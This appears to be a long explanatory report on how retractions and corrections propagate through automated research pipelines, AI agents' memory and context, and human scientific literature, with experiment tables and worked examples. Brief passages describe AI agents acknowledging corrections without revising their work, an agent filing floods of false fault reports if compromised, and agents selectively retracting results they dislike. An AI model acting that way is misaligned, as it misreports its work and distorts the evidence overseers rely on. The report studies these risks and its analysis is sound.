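That makes 60 cases with two final results each. Every policy for checking and releasing results ran on the same 60 cases, so the researchers could compare the policies in pairs. A separate program then judged which results were valid. The planted faults affected 55 of the 120 results.

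| Policy | Valid, DNA table (of 60) | Valid, epidemic (of 60) | Invalid results released | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run all checks, stop everything at the first failure | 26 | 22 | 0 | 13.00 |
| Run all checks, stop only the affected branch | 32 | 32 | 0 | 15.50 |
| Repair by fixed rules, with no optional checks in practice | 42 | 41 | 37 | 11.07 |
| Estimate the risk from the result alone | 2 | 49 | 0 | 15.80 |
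| Estimate the risk from the result and its upstream steps | 51 | 49 | 0 | 19.65 |
| Fixed rules, with optional checks at random | 52 | 49 | 3 | 21.76 |
| Fixed rules, with every optional check | 56 | 56 | 0 | 25.17 |

The valid results in the table are those that the harness released and didn't later retract. The costs are in units the researchers assigned to each action.

Stopping only the affected branch saved 16 sound results that a complete stop would have lost. Repairs saved more, but the policy with fixed rules also released 37 invalid results. It was supposed to run optional checks when a mandatory check came close to failing, but that never happened. As a result, it missed all 20 results affected by errors in the shared step, all 10 affected by errors in one branch, and 7 of the 15 affected by faults that a late notice revealed. This policy would look better than stopping the affected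 branch if judged only by cost and number of valid results.

Adding every optional check prevented all 37 invalid releases. It cost an extra 14.10 units per case, or about 23 units for each invalid release prevented. By comparison, all seven steps of the DNA workflow together cost about 10 units in one recorded run. The checks also raised the number of valid results from 83 to 112, because the harness could repair the faults it found.

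The policies that estimate risk are meant to provide the same safety with fewer checks. Acharya and colleagues set a penalty of 150 units for releasing an invalid result and 30 for failing to deliver a valid one. An invalid release incurs both penalties, so releasing a result that has a probability p of being invalid has an expected penalty of 180p. Withholding it has a penalty of 30, so releasing has the lower expected penalty if p is below 30/180, or one in six.

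With information about upstream steps, this policy ran 31% fewer optional checks than the most thorough one and released nothing invalid, but it delivered 12 fewer valid results. When roughly the same number of checks were placed at random, three invalid results were released. That difference is too small to show that the risk estimates placed the checks better than chance. Without the upstream information, the policy was safe on the DNA workflow mainly because it released almost nothing, holding back even the 20 results that had no fault.

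How often the policy withholds a result also depends heavily on how much worse an invalid release is assumed to be than a missing result. In 477 recorded decisions from an earlier stage, the policy with upstream information withheld the result 59 times when the researchers treated an invalid release as five times as bad. It withheld the result 399 times when they treated it as 20 times as bad, and never when they treated it as twice as bad.

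Three open-weight language models also worked inside the harness. They chose repairs from a menu and reviewed results before release, but couldn't override a failed check. With Llama 3.3 and Mistral Small 3.2, the outcomes were identical to those without a model. Gemma 3 reduced the number of valid results from 100 to 84 under the policy that used upstream information. None of the three improved any policy, and neither did two commercial models tried later. The test is weak evidence of how well a model could review research, because the reviewer saw only results that had passed every check run on them, was told to approve such results, and approved all 846. The models also had few ways to help, since they couldn't design a new check or look for a cause outside the menu.

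The same researchers designed the faults and the checks, so the zeros in the table don't show that a harness would catch every real error. A real pipeline may have no check for the fault it contains, as with the invented bug in L.

### A correction that arrives just in time

One recorded run from the development stage shows a correction from start to finish. Programs that look for variants in a stretch of DNA can also examine some bases on either side, called padding. The researchers swapped the labels "50" and "100" for one method's padding in the workflow's copy of the published table. Both labels are plausible, so no mandatory check could detect the swap.

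All seven steps ran and passed their mandatory checks. The report on settings put 50 bases of padding first, with an average accuracy score of 0.284, against 0.247 for 100. Before the harness had released anything, an erratum arrived with the corrected table. The harness marked the table and the six versions built from it as invalid, rebuilt the table and ran the other six steps again. Now 100 bases came first, with 0.269 against 0.262. In the ranking, the two versions of the affected method swapped 9th and 12th place.

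The second pass used 10.25 units, the same as the first. The harness kept the seven old versions in its history but released only the new reports. Calculating the averages directly from the corrected table gave exactly the same values.

If the erratum had arrived after release, the harness would have recorded a retraction without recomputing anything. Anyone who had already chosen 50 bases because of the first report would have had to find out separately.

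### Retracting the replacement too

A late notice can also remove a correct result. Suppose an optional check finds the fault in the shared table before release. The harness builds a new table, recomputes the reports and releases them. Then the erratum arrives, and it identifies the table but not the faulty version. The harness therefore retracts every report built on any version of that table, including the recomputed ones.

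In the tests, late notices led to seven retractions under the policy with fixed rules and no optional checks, and all seven results were invalid. Late notices also led to seven retractions under the policy with every optional check, but all seven results were valid because the harness had already repaired the faults. Without these needless retractions, that policy would have delivered 119 valid results instead of 112.

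Acharya and colleagues note that attaching notices to versions would solve the problem. In the invented example, the notice would apply to version 1 of L, which mislabels certain conversations. If the team had already fixed the script and rebuilt D and P from version 2, the rebuilt D and P would stay in use. If the notice named only "L", a copy that arrived late could make the team repeat 13 hours of work unnecessarily.

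Naming a single version is also risky, because version 2 may contain the same bug. Whoever issues the notice should include a conversation that L gets wrong, so that others can try it on each version. If a version fails, the notice applies to it, but passing this one test doesn't prove that a version is sound.

### Who may retract a result

A report of an error can itself be wrong. Suppose an agent misreads the labelling rules and reports a bug in a correct version of L. The team "fixes" L and rebuilds D and P. The new versions depend on the false report, as does everything built on them. To undo the damage, the team has to treat the report like any other upstream result and withdraw it, with the withdrawal cascading to everything that depends on it.

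Systems differ in how easily they can reverse a withdrawal. In a truth maintenance system, cancelling the bug report restores all the old conclusions. In the ledger that Kumar and colleagues built, rejected evidence stays rejected, so if the team rejected E2 by mistake, they would have to register it again as a new record and reconnect it to C1 and C2. This keeps the history clear, but somebody may forget a connection. The ledger also has no separate "under investigation" state for evidence. Kim and colleagues say that undoing a repair in Retro would require extra snapshots and an updated graph, but they don't test this.

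A pipeline could separate suspending a result from retracting it. Any agent or person could suspend a result by reporting a specific fault, which would stop new work from using the result. By the one-in-six rule, even a report with a one in five chance of being right would justify suspension if the fault would make the result invalid. Retraction would require somebody to confirm the fault by reproducing it. Since a suspended result would keep its files and connections, lifting the suspension would take almost no work.

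Suspensions still need limits, because an agent could halt the pipeline by filing a hundred false reports a day, either by accident or because an attacker had taken control of the agent. One remedy is to require each report to include a test that a program can run in a minute, such as a conversation with the label L gave it and the label the rules require. Some real faults have no such test, so people also need a way to suspend a result on their own judgment.

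The maker of a result knows it best but may be reluctant to retract it, while someone with a competing result may be too eager to. Even correct retractions can distort the evidence if agents look for faults only in results they dislike. Suppose twelve experiments bear on a claim, six for and six against, and half of each group have a serious fault. An agent that checks only the six against will correctly retract three of them, leaving six experiments for the claim and three against. The agent whose claim is at stake therefore shouldn't choose which results to check.

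Kumar and colleagues' ledger records who made each change and why, which helps a team find patterns of one-sided or mistaken retractions. The ledger can reveal partial tampering, but someone with full access could rewrite the whole ledger unless an outside party has signed a copy. In the tests of the release harness, all the late notices concerned faults that the researchers had planted. Researchers have not yet tested how such a system would handle false notices, or two agents that disagree about whether a result is faulty.

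## Removing a withdrawn result from AI agents' memory and context

The team in the invented lie-detector example has withdrawn the faulty dataset, detector P and everything built on them. But the AI agents that worked on the project may still have copies of the old conclusions in their context or memory. An agent's context is the text its language model reads in the current session, including the agent's own earlier messages. Its memory is what the software keeps between sessions and puts back into the context when it seems relevant.

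Suppose an agent saved the note "P beats the rival detector" in March, and the team fixed the labelling script, L, in May. If somebody asks in June which detector to use, the software finds the note because it matches the question, and the agent recommends P. Agents also save summaries of past sessions, tool outputs, and procedures that worked before, such as "filter transcripts with P before training". None of these changes when somebody corrects the original result.

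Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured the harm of leaving outdated answers in an AI assistant's memory. They gave an assistant 24 facts about a fictional supply chain, six of them wrong. The assistant answered yes-or-no questions about the facts and saved its answers, and the researchers later corrected the wrong facts. On 462 questions after the corrections, the assistant was right 90.7% of the time when the outdated answers stayed in its memory and 99.6% when the researchers removed them. Accuracy was 99.1% when they replaced each outdated answer with an unrelated one of the same length, so the harm came from the content of the outdated answers, not from the extra text.

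### Withdrawing first and repairing afterwards

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, propose a method for cleaning up this kind of memory. It needs a dependency graph of everything the agent has saved. It has four steps:

1. Withdraw the whole cascade. When somebody deletes or corrects an item, or a tool changes the way it works, the software follows the arrows and blocks everything downstream.
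2. Work out how to replace each blocked item. The software might repeat a calculation or have a language model rewrite a summary from sources that are still valid. If too little valid material is left, the item stays out.
3. Choose which replacements are worth making.
4. Make them in order and test them. A replacement goes into use only if it passes and the software has also repaired every withdrawn item it draws on.

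Skipping the first step cut the repair time by about half in tests, but the agent could then use every faulty item until the repair was finished. The tests in the last step also need to be broad, because a check of the format alone wrongly passed 88.6% of cases, and a check of how well the replacement did its task wrongly passed 29.8%.

### Choosing repairs with a minimum cut

The third step is difficult because some repairs are useless without others. Suppose the team has rebuilt P, and one agent's memory contains five withdrawn items. The net benefit of a repair is its value minus half its cost.

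| Withdrawn item (all invented) | Needs | Value | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of P's verdicts | No other item here | 1 | 8 | −3 |
| Note on which lies P catches | The table | 5 | 6 | +2 |
| Procedure for filtering transcripts | The table | 4 | 4 | +2 |
| Comparison of P with older detectors | No other item here | 1 | 12 | −5 |
| Summary of the comparison | The comparison | 5 | 4 | +3 |

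Repairing the table and the note gives −3 + 2 = −1, and so does repairing the table and the procedure, so neither pair is worth repairing alone. But repairing all three gives +1. The comparison and its summary give −2 together, so they should stay withdrawn.

In general, let wᵢ be the value of repairing item i, cᵢ its cost, and λ the weight on costs, which is one half here. Set xᵢ to 1 for a repair and 0 otherwise. The aim is to

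maximize Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ)xᵢ, subject to xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever i needs j.

Five items have 32 combinations, but fifty have more than a quadrillion. MemoRepair avoids trying them all by treating the problem as a network of pipes between a source and a drain. Pipes run from the source to each item with a positive net benefit, and from each item with a negative net benefit to the drain, each with a capacity equal to the size of the benefit or loss. A pipe of unlimited capacity also runs from each item to every item it depends on.

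A cut is a set of pipes whose removal stops all flow from the source to the drain. The minimum cut has the smallest total capacity, and standard algorithms find it quickly. In the example, water can flow from the source through the note and the procedure to the table, and then to the drain. The table's pipe to the drain has a capacity of 3, while the two pipes from the source have a total capacity of 4, so the minimum cut includes the table's pipe. For the other pair, the summary's pipe from the source has a capacity of 3 and the comparison's pipe to the drain has a capacity of 5, so the minimum cut includes the summary's pipe. Its total capacity is therefore 3 + 3 = 6.

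The items to repair are those still connected to the source, namely the note, the procedure and the table. Each pipe in the cut stands for a loss the team accepts or a benefit it gives up. The positive benefits add up to 7, and subtracting the cut's total of 6 leaves a net gain of 1. No minimum cut includes an unlimited pipe, so the method never repairs the note without the table.

A simpler rule, which picked items by their value relative to cost, restored fewer items in every test and cost more. If the team sets a fixed budget instead of a weight on costs, the problem becomes a knapsack problem with dependencies, which a single minimum cut can't solve in general.

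### Most withdrawn items stayed out

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on records of agents using online tools (ToolBench) and doing long tasks with memory (MemoryArena). They also ran six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM. After a deletion, a correction or a change to a tool, these systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items in use, and at least 92% of the agents' later actions drew on invalid information.

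With MemoRepair, both figures were zero, as they must be if the graph is complete, because the method blocks everything it can reach. The amount of blocked material that was later restored is more informative.

| Test | Restored by MemoRepair | Restored by attempting every repair | MemoRepair's cost, as a share of attempting every repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 22.4% | 24.6% | 61% |
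| ToolBench, correction | 45.1% | 48.8% | 57% |
| ToolBench, tool change | 36.5% | 38.7% | 66% |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.1% | 5.5% | 62% |
| MemoryArena, correction | 33.1% | 35.6% | 76% |
| MemoryArena, tool change | 17.0% | 18.4% | 64% |

The minimum cut saved a quarter to two fifths of the cost and gave up few repairs. But in every test, most withdrawn items were not restored, even when the software attempted every repair. The percentages exclude items the software had already classified as impossible to replace, so the share of all withdrawn items that it restored was even lower. The share was lowest after deletions, because many saved records and answers couldn't be rebuilt without the deleted item. A research team would more often make corrections, where the fixed version of L can replace the old one. Even then, its agents would lose more than half of the affected items and have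 to redo some of that work.

When 1% of the arrows were missing, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and when 5% were missing, 61.8% did. These rates are far higher than in the ledger tests by Kumar and colleagues, and are roughly what would happen if each item lay at the end of a chain of 19 arrows. Memories in which summaries draw on earlier summaries may be especially vulnerable to missing arrows.

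These figures include every affected item that stays in use, even if it is correct, and Chae and colleagues object to this. In their supply-chain tests, only about a quarter of the answers downstream of a corrected fact were wrong afterwards, yet MemoRepair at its default setting selected all 2,659 it could reach for repair. For research, it still seems right to withdraw all affected items at first, but the team could check which ones are wrong before starting repairs that take a lot of work.

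### Repairing what an agent did with a false memory

MemoRepair cleans up what an agent has saved, but a false memory may also have led the agent to make plans, call tools and give answers. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* covers these too, with a method called dependency-guided rollback repair that starts after somebody has identified the false memory.

The software first builds a graph of what the agent read, claimed, planned, did and saved. It then traces what came from the false memory, leaving out steps that merely happened later. It keeps any affected steps that have independent support, then uses fixed rules to delete the false memory and select what else to discard. Finally, the agent repeats the discarded steps that matter for its last answer. Undoing an action outside the software, such as a purchase, requires a separate compensating action.

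In 150 invented cases about shopping, travel and customer support, the repaired agent gave the right answer 85.3% of the time. The best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair, was right 77.3% of the time and used 72% more model calls. When the researchers loaded the repaired memory into a new session and asked the same question again, 26.6% of the repairs that had succeeded now failed, compared with 12.1% for the alternative.

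Multiplying the success rates of the two stages gives a different ranking. Rollback repair made lasting repairs in 63% of cases (0.853 × 0.734), and the alternative did so in 68% (0.773 × 0.879). Repeating almost every step, not just the ones that mattered for the answer, raised this to 78% but took 24 model calls per case instead of 5.7. On 50 longer cases adapted from another benchmark, rollback repair made lasting repairs in 64%, against 52% for the next best method. For a research agent that will use its memory for months, lasting repairs matter more than the first answer.

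The check for independent support is also too lenient. It keeps a step as long as one of its sources is unaffected, even if that source supports only part of the step. In the lie-detector example, it would keep C2, the claim that needs both experiments, because E2 is still valid. The benchmark could hardly reveal this problem in saved conclusions, because the check found support for 141 of the 143 in question and the method didn't set aside any of them.

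### How a system knows that an old memory depended on the bad result

MemoRepair and rollback repair both need the arrows before they start. Three other systems get them in different ways.

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to compare each new piece of evidence with the old memories. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the model has to detect that the new address replaces the old one. The software then follows links from the Sydney address to memories that relied on it, such as restaurant suggestions. But the researchers supplied those links by hand, so PACMI doesn't solve the problem of finding them.

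Following the arrows also made little difference to its answers. PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions with this step and 11 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, and the model could see five items at a time, usually including the new evidence. PACMI also keeps outdated memories and marks them as history, which is useful for research because a team that later has to review decision K, to drop the rival detector, will need to know what its agents believed at the time. Another method, which rewrote outdated memories, answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly.

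TRACE, a system by Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), looks for dependencies afterwards, by checking an agent's memory when the agent returns to a project that others have continued. It first applies any recorded replacements and expiry dates, then has a language model search the recent changes for any that might undermine an old memory. A second check examines each suspected pair of change and memory. For example, a change of destination makes an old train recommendation useless even if nobody mentions the train.

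On a benchmark of such unstated changes, TRACE scored 52.3% with one model, against 30.0% for the best of five simpler policies. Without the search for unstated dependencies, its score fell by 26 points. TRACE used about 2.3 times as many tokens as the simpler policies, and it did worse after longer absences, when there were more changes to search. In a smaller comparison, a system called CUPMem, which updates the memory as each change arrives, scored 80.6% against TRACE's 58.9%, but used four times as many tokens as TRACE.

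In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have the model write down what a conclusion depends on when it saves the conclusion. Their system, Tether, is for agents that check things before publishing them. Suppose an agent finds that an analysis passes its checks, partly because the dataset behind it passed. Months later, a notice withdraws the dataset without mentioning the analysis. Tether has saved the exact version of the dataset with the verdict on the analysis. When the agent next looks up the analysis, the software follows the saved links through the whole memory and shows the verdict as unsettled, so the agent checks again.

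In tests on simulated conversations about software, manufacturing and research, an agent using Tether published 0.3% of the items that had a fault somewhere upstream. An agent with the same memory but no links published 62%. The Tether agent also made 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked everything. Distrusting every old verdict after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

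These results depend on people mentioning an item's dependencies in the same message that asks for the check. The agent published 9.4% of the items with a fault upstream when the dependencies came up in an earlier session, and 22.1% when they came up in a later one. It published 40 of the 81 faulty items that had a missing link in their chain of dependencies, but only 1 of the 370 with a complete chain. With a weaker model, which often failed to record links and faults, the agent published 30% of the faulty items even when the dependencies came in the same message.

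| Method | Where its dependencies come from | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| MemoRepair | A complete graph supplied in advance | Anything absent from the graph |
| Rollback repair | A log the agent's software keeps as it works | Anything the software doesn't log |
| PACMI | Links the researchers supplied | Anything they left out |
| TRACE | Recorded links, then a language model's search | Links the model overlooks, especially after long absences |
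| Tether | A language model's notes when it saves a verdict | Dependencies that come up in another session |

Recording dependencies immediately, as Tether does, seems the best starting point for research, because the agent still has the relevant material in its context. A search like TRACE's could then look for dependencies the agent missed. Where missing even one would do serious harm, it is safer to check everything again. The records should also include versions. Xu and colleagues examined three formats for moving memories between AI systems and found that all three include provenance, but none records which version of a definition a conclusion used.

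An agent may not need to record every dependency. Chae and colleagues asked a model to name only the memories that supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, the links it named covered about half of the items downstream of an error, but 95–100% of the wrong ones. An equal number of random links with the same accuracy covered about two thirds of the wrong ones.

The selective record works because the model nearly always named enough inputs to support the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion needs either A or B, both are true, and the model records only A. If B turns out to be false, the conclusion still stands. If A turns out to be false, the system works the conclusion out again from all its inputs, including B. The system therefore needs the full list of inputs for the repair, even though it doesn't use that list to decide what to withdraw. The approach saves nothing when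 a conclusion needs every input, as C2 does.

### Dropping the support but keeping the conclusion

Deleting a bad result from memory doesn't help an agent that has already read it in its current session. The agent's language model has to work out what follows from the retraction. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested this with ten open-weight models, all much smaller than today's strongest.

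In their simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority. The model picks B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. The answer should still be B, because B has the highest score. In other versions, another candidate scores higher, so the answer should change.

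The models got the first question right every time. After the retraction, they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change, but in only 46.7% of those where the original answer still had good support and should stay the same. On two sets of logic problems, they were right in about 30% of the cases where the answer should stay the same, but those problems were harder, and the models had got only 53–63% right before the retraction. On a set of questions about changing situations, the models did slightly worse when the answer should change than when it should stay the same.

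An agent told only that E1 is withdrawn might itself over-invalidate, giving up C1 although E2 is enough to support it. In some of their written reasoning, the models seemed to treat a candidate's loss of priority as a reason to rule that candidate out, rather than as the loss of one reason to choose them.

Letting the models reason briefly before answering raised the 46.7% figure to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence added only about 3 points on average across the four sets of problems. Training them on examples added 32 to 53 points, depending on the set, but training on the simple task alone added only 2 to 6 points on the other sets. The models may have learned the pattern of each task more than a general habit of rechecking.

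Stronger models would probably do better, but a pipeline doesn't have to rely on that. A program that stores support sets can determine that C1 is still supported and C2 is not, and give the agent that result along with the retraction.

### Telling an agent or restarting it

A team could tell an agent about a retraction and let it carry on, or restart the agent with a clean context. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) compared these approaches using seven small open-weight models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. In each conversation, a user argued repeatedly for a wrong answer. Shnaidman tested whether the model then went back to answering as it would have in a clean conversation.

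| What happened after the false claims | Full recovery (of 14 pairs of model and question set) |
|---|---|
| The user took them back, a system message told the model to ignore them, or the model had to check its answer | 2–3 |
| A neutral summary replaced the conversation | 11 |
| A restatement of the facts of the task replaced it | 12 |
| The experimenter removed the conversation | 14 |

The last result is almost guaranteed, because removing the false claims leaves nearly the same text as the clean conversation. The low numbers for the messages are more informative. Adding reliable evidence while keeping the conversation also worked well, raising accuracy from 36.8% to 92.9%, but the benchmark supplied that evidence. A research team would need to have the corrected result already.

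A pushy user can mislead an agent, and so can the agent's own earlier replies. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) explains that each reply contains the model's understanding of the task at that point, which can pull later replies back towards an old mistake. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that earlier replies had harmful effects in about 14% of the turns in 150 conversations. In one case, settings for one plotting method appeared in code for another.

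An agent may also accept a correction without acting on it. In the coding tasks of *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026), models acknowledged a correction 93.5% of the time but revised their work only 86.4% of the time. In the writing tasks, they revised their work more often than they acknowledged the correction. A team should therefore check the agent's work instead of relying on its reply.

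A clean context may help when an agent retries a failed task, though the size of the benefit is uncertain. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) uses figures from a set of real software bugs, where a first attempt succeeds 76.1% of the time and a retry with the failed attempt still in the context succeeds 11.3% of the time. At those rates, three attempts fix 81.2% of the bugs (1 − 0.239 × 0.887²). If every attempt started clean and had the full 76.1% chance, three would fix 98.6% (1 − 0.239³), which is 17.4 percentage points more. But a bug that the first attempt failed to fix is probably harder than average, so a clean second attempt would have a lower chance of success than the first. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes the same 17.4-point gap as the error from assuming that retries are independent.

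Restarting also throws away good work. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a release needs both a piece of software and an audit, and the audit turns out to be invalid. On the paper's scale, doing nothing has an expected loss of 1/4 and correcting only the audit has a loss of 0. Resetting both the software and the audit has a loss of 1/8, because in half the cases the software was already finished and the agent builds it again. Wiping an agent's whole memory also did worse in the tests of rollback repair, where it led to the right answer in 40.7% of cases, compared with 85.3% for the targeted repair.

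Restarting with a context that the software builds from the corrected records is probably the best option for most research agents. This context would include the task, the corrected results, and the conclusions that still stand, with the evidence for them. The software has to remove the withdrawn result from the agent's memory before the restart, or the agent may retrieve the old notes as soon as it starts. Agents can continue without a restart if their logs contain no trace of the withdrawn result.

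If an agent is far into a long experiment, the team could tell it about the retraction and give the same question to a second agent with a clean context. If their answers differ, the first agent should restart with a clean context too.

The new context should also include a short notice of the retraction, because an agent that doesn't know about the bug in L could find an old report on P outside the team's records and start using it again.

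## What retraction notices do and fail to do in human science

A journal publishes a retraction notice when it decides that readers can no longer rely on a paper. The notice is much like the lie-detector team's message to its agents about the bug in L, but human readers can't be restarted with a clean context. Whether the error stops spreading depends on who sees the notice and what they do next.

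### How a notice travels

Journals mostly follow guidelines from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an advisory organization. COPE defines a retraction as an alert that a paper has such serious flaws, from fraud or honest error, that readers can't rely on its findings. The findings may still be true, as with an invalidated result in a pipeline. In less certain cases, journals can publish a milder notice, the expression of concern, which warns of possible problems and may lead to a retraction.

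Authors seldom initiate retractions. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, examined 1,330 retracted medical trials. Journals had initiated 85% of the retractions, and the trials' authors only 9%.

*Managing Retractions and their Afterlife* (Curty, 2025) explains that COPE wants the journal to give its reasons for retracting a paper and to keep the paper online, clearly marked as retracted. The notice is a separate document, which the publisher registers with Crossref, an organization that keeps records of publications. The notice's Crossref record points to the retracted paper, and other search services and library catalogues can then copy this information.

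Publishers don't register every retraction, so the journalists at Retraction Watch have kept their own database. Crossref acquired it in 2023 to fill gaps in its records and has since added the entries to the service that other organizations' software can query.

*Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), from the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), is the standard for passing on this information. It is meant to make a paper's status visible to both people and software. Publishers should, for example, put "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title and update the paper's record. Some have instead deleted the record, or given the notice and the paper the same DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication. The standard is voluntary and doesn't cover ordinary corrections. An automated research pipeline needs notice of those too, since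 papers with errors are often corrected without being withdrawn. OpenAI, for example, revised 14 of its mathematics manuscripts and withdrew only three.

Besides retractions, the database lists corrections, expressions of concern and papers that journals have replaced. In *Retracted, but still cited*, Thornhill (2026) found 2,471 publications in it that nobody had retracted. One was a widely used protocol for COVID tests, which its journal had only corrected. Software that copied the database and treated every entry as a retraction would over-invalidate by withdrawing all of them.

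Even a notice that reaches every database marks only the retracted paper. It doesn't list the papers that used the result, and nobody has to re-examine them. Some services alert researchers when a journal retracts a paper they have cited, but the researchers can ignore the alert.

### How long it takes, and who notices

Half of the 1,330 trials stayed in the literature for more than 21.3 months before retraction, and a quarter stayed for more than seven years. In 21.3 months, an automated pipeline adding 1,000 results a day would add about 650,000. These times exclude faulty trials that nobody has retracted yet.

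The delay includes both the time until somebody notices the error and the time the journal takes to act. Journals rarely disclose when they first heard of a problem, so the time they take is hard to measure. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate of 22.1 months from a complaint to the journal's first correction. *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that in November 2026 a committee of the US National Academies recommended that editors finish most reviews within 12 weeks and nearly all within six months. COPE asks only for a prompt response. The committee's chair, Randy Schekman, also wants to make it easier for authors to correct honest mistakes, because many fear that others will take a retraction as a sign of misconduct.

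Researchers keep citing papers after they are retracted. Thornhill matched the retractions in the database with an open index of citations and found 979,533 citations to 46,425 retracted papers. Of the citations with a usable date, about a third (323,756) came after the retraction. Some of the citing papers were probably finished before the notice appeared, but leaving out the first year after retraction still gives about a fifth (207,410). The median number of citations after retraction is three per paper, but Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism has had 1,519 since its retraction in 2010.

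Citing a retracted paper can be reasonable, for instance in a history of the vaccine scare, but authors rarely mention the retraction. Bakker (2025), in *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice*, says about 5% of citations mention it. Presumably some of the other authors didn't know about the retraction and some knew but didn't say so.

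### Recalculating 3,902 analyses

The 1,330 trials come from VITALITY, the closest anyone has come so far to recomputing downstream science on a large scale. It covers meta-analyses, which combine the figures from several trials into one estimate of how well a treatment works. A systematic review, which gathers the research on a medical question, may contain many meta-analyses.

Xu and colleagues went through 82,398 citations to the retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had used data from at least one. The reviews contained 4,095 suitable meta-analyses. Sixty trained student volunteers copied out the figures in two separate groups, which agreed 95.6% of the time. For each meta-analysis, the team first reproduced the published result, then repeated the same calculation without the retracted trials. It reproduced 3,902 of the original results. Most of the others failed because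 the reviews hadn't fully reported their data or methods.

| What changed after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Which treatment looked better | 8.4% |
| Whether the result was statistically significant | 16.0% |
| At least one of these | 20.6% |
| Both | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

The percentages allow for the fact that many of the meta-analyses share a trial or come from the same review.

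One meta-analysis compared two drugs for nausea after surgery, droperidol and granisetron. Across all 19 trials, patients given droperidol had a 36% higher risk of nausea than those given granisetron. Sixteen of the trials had been retracted. In the remaining three, the risk with droperidol was 6% lower, with a margin of error from 33% lower to 33% higher, so those trials no longer showed a clear difference between the drugs.

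About four fifths of the meta-analyses kept both their direction and their significance. A build system would use early cutoff here and not redo later work that relied only on direction and significance. Nobody could have known in advance which meta-analyses would change, though small ones were more likely to. The odds of a change in direction were 2.6 times as high with 10 trials as with 20 or more, so a team with limited time should start with the smallest.

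The 3.9% figure includes meta-analyses that had no trials left, and therefore no evidence either way, so it is not the share of conclusions that were reversed. There may be many such meta-analyses, since every trial had been retracted in 205 of the 4,095.

Recalculating a meta-analysis without a retracted trial doesn't necessarily bring the result closer to the truth. It shows how much the analysis relied on the trial, not how wrong the trial was. The direction of the result changed about as often when the retraction had nothing to do with data problems (8.0%) as when it did (8.5%). A journal may retract a trial because it lacked ethical approval, and removing such a trial can discard sound data. To fully redo the analysis, somebody would have to correct the data or run the trial again, and that is impossible if the patients never existed.

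Few reviewers do any of this themselves. Of the 847 reviews, 324 came out after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so a search of the database could have caught the retraction before publication. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, reviewers corrected only about 5% of systematic reviews after a retraction.

### Five papers and two swapped columns

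An error in a computer program can spread in the same way. In the early 2000s, Geoffrey Chang's laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute worked out the shapes of two proteins that pump substances across bacterial membranes. Researchers do this by firing X-rays at a protein crystal and measuring the resulting pattern of spots. Small differences between paired spots show which of two mirror-image shapes is correct.

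A homemade laboratory program swapped the two data columns that held the pairs. This reversed the sign of every difference, so the calculations produced the mirror image. In 2006, a Swiss team published the structure of a related protein that looked very different, and Chang traced the conflict to the program. His group retracted three papers in *Science* that December and two in other journals soon afterwards.

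All five papers depended on the program, so a dependency graph that included it would have connected them at once. The group's retraction letter also named the cause, so readers could tell that the X-ray measurements were sound. The group published new structures of both proteins in 2007. But the retractions covered only the group's five papers. Hundreds of papers by other scientists had cited them, and those scientists had to decide for themselves what was still valid.

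### Why citations make a poor dependency graph

Citations are the only record of which papers might depend on which that covers most of science, but they include far too many papers that don't depend on the work they cite. VITALITY went through 82,398 citations and found only 847 reviews that had used the trials' data. About three quarters of the trials contributed to none of these reviews. Other papers may have relied on a trial in other ways, such as by copying its dose.

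A citation search would also miss work that used a homemade program like Chang's, because authors rarely cite such programs. Some reviews list the trials they used only in supplementary files, where Xu and colleagues may have missed them.

In *Retraction without Traction*, Stade and Williams propose using the PageTrust algorithm to calculate how doubt spreads from a retracted paper through the citation network. This could help people choose which papers to check first, but would be a poor basis for withdrawing anything, because a citation made in passing looks the same in the network as one made for a shared dataset.

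### Datasets without a register

Retracted datasets are harder to track than retracted papers. Curty found no central register of them, and the Retraction Watch database doesn't index them. A search across data repositories found 40 records marked as retracted, only 13 of which contained actual data.

Twelve of the 13 datasets had a warning in the title, but only one repository blocked new downloads. People had downloaded the datasets 3,593 times, yet none had more than two citations, mostly from the papers that the data came with. A download doesn't prove that somebody used the data, but the gap suggests that citations are a poor measure of use here. Copies also survive on other websites and inside larger datasets. If the lie-detector team had published its dataset, D, a notice on the original page would not reach someone who had already merged D into a bigger collection.

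### AI tools and retracted papers

An AI research agent can learn of a retraction from its model's training or by looking it up. Training is an unreliable source. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers, without internet access. The models wrongly labeled 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted. When they identified a retraction, their explanation was often wrong.

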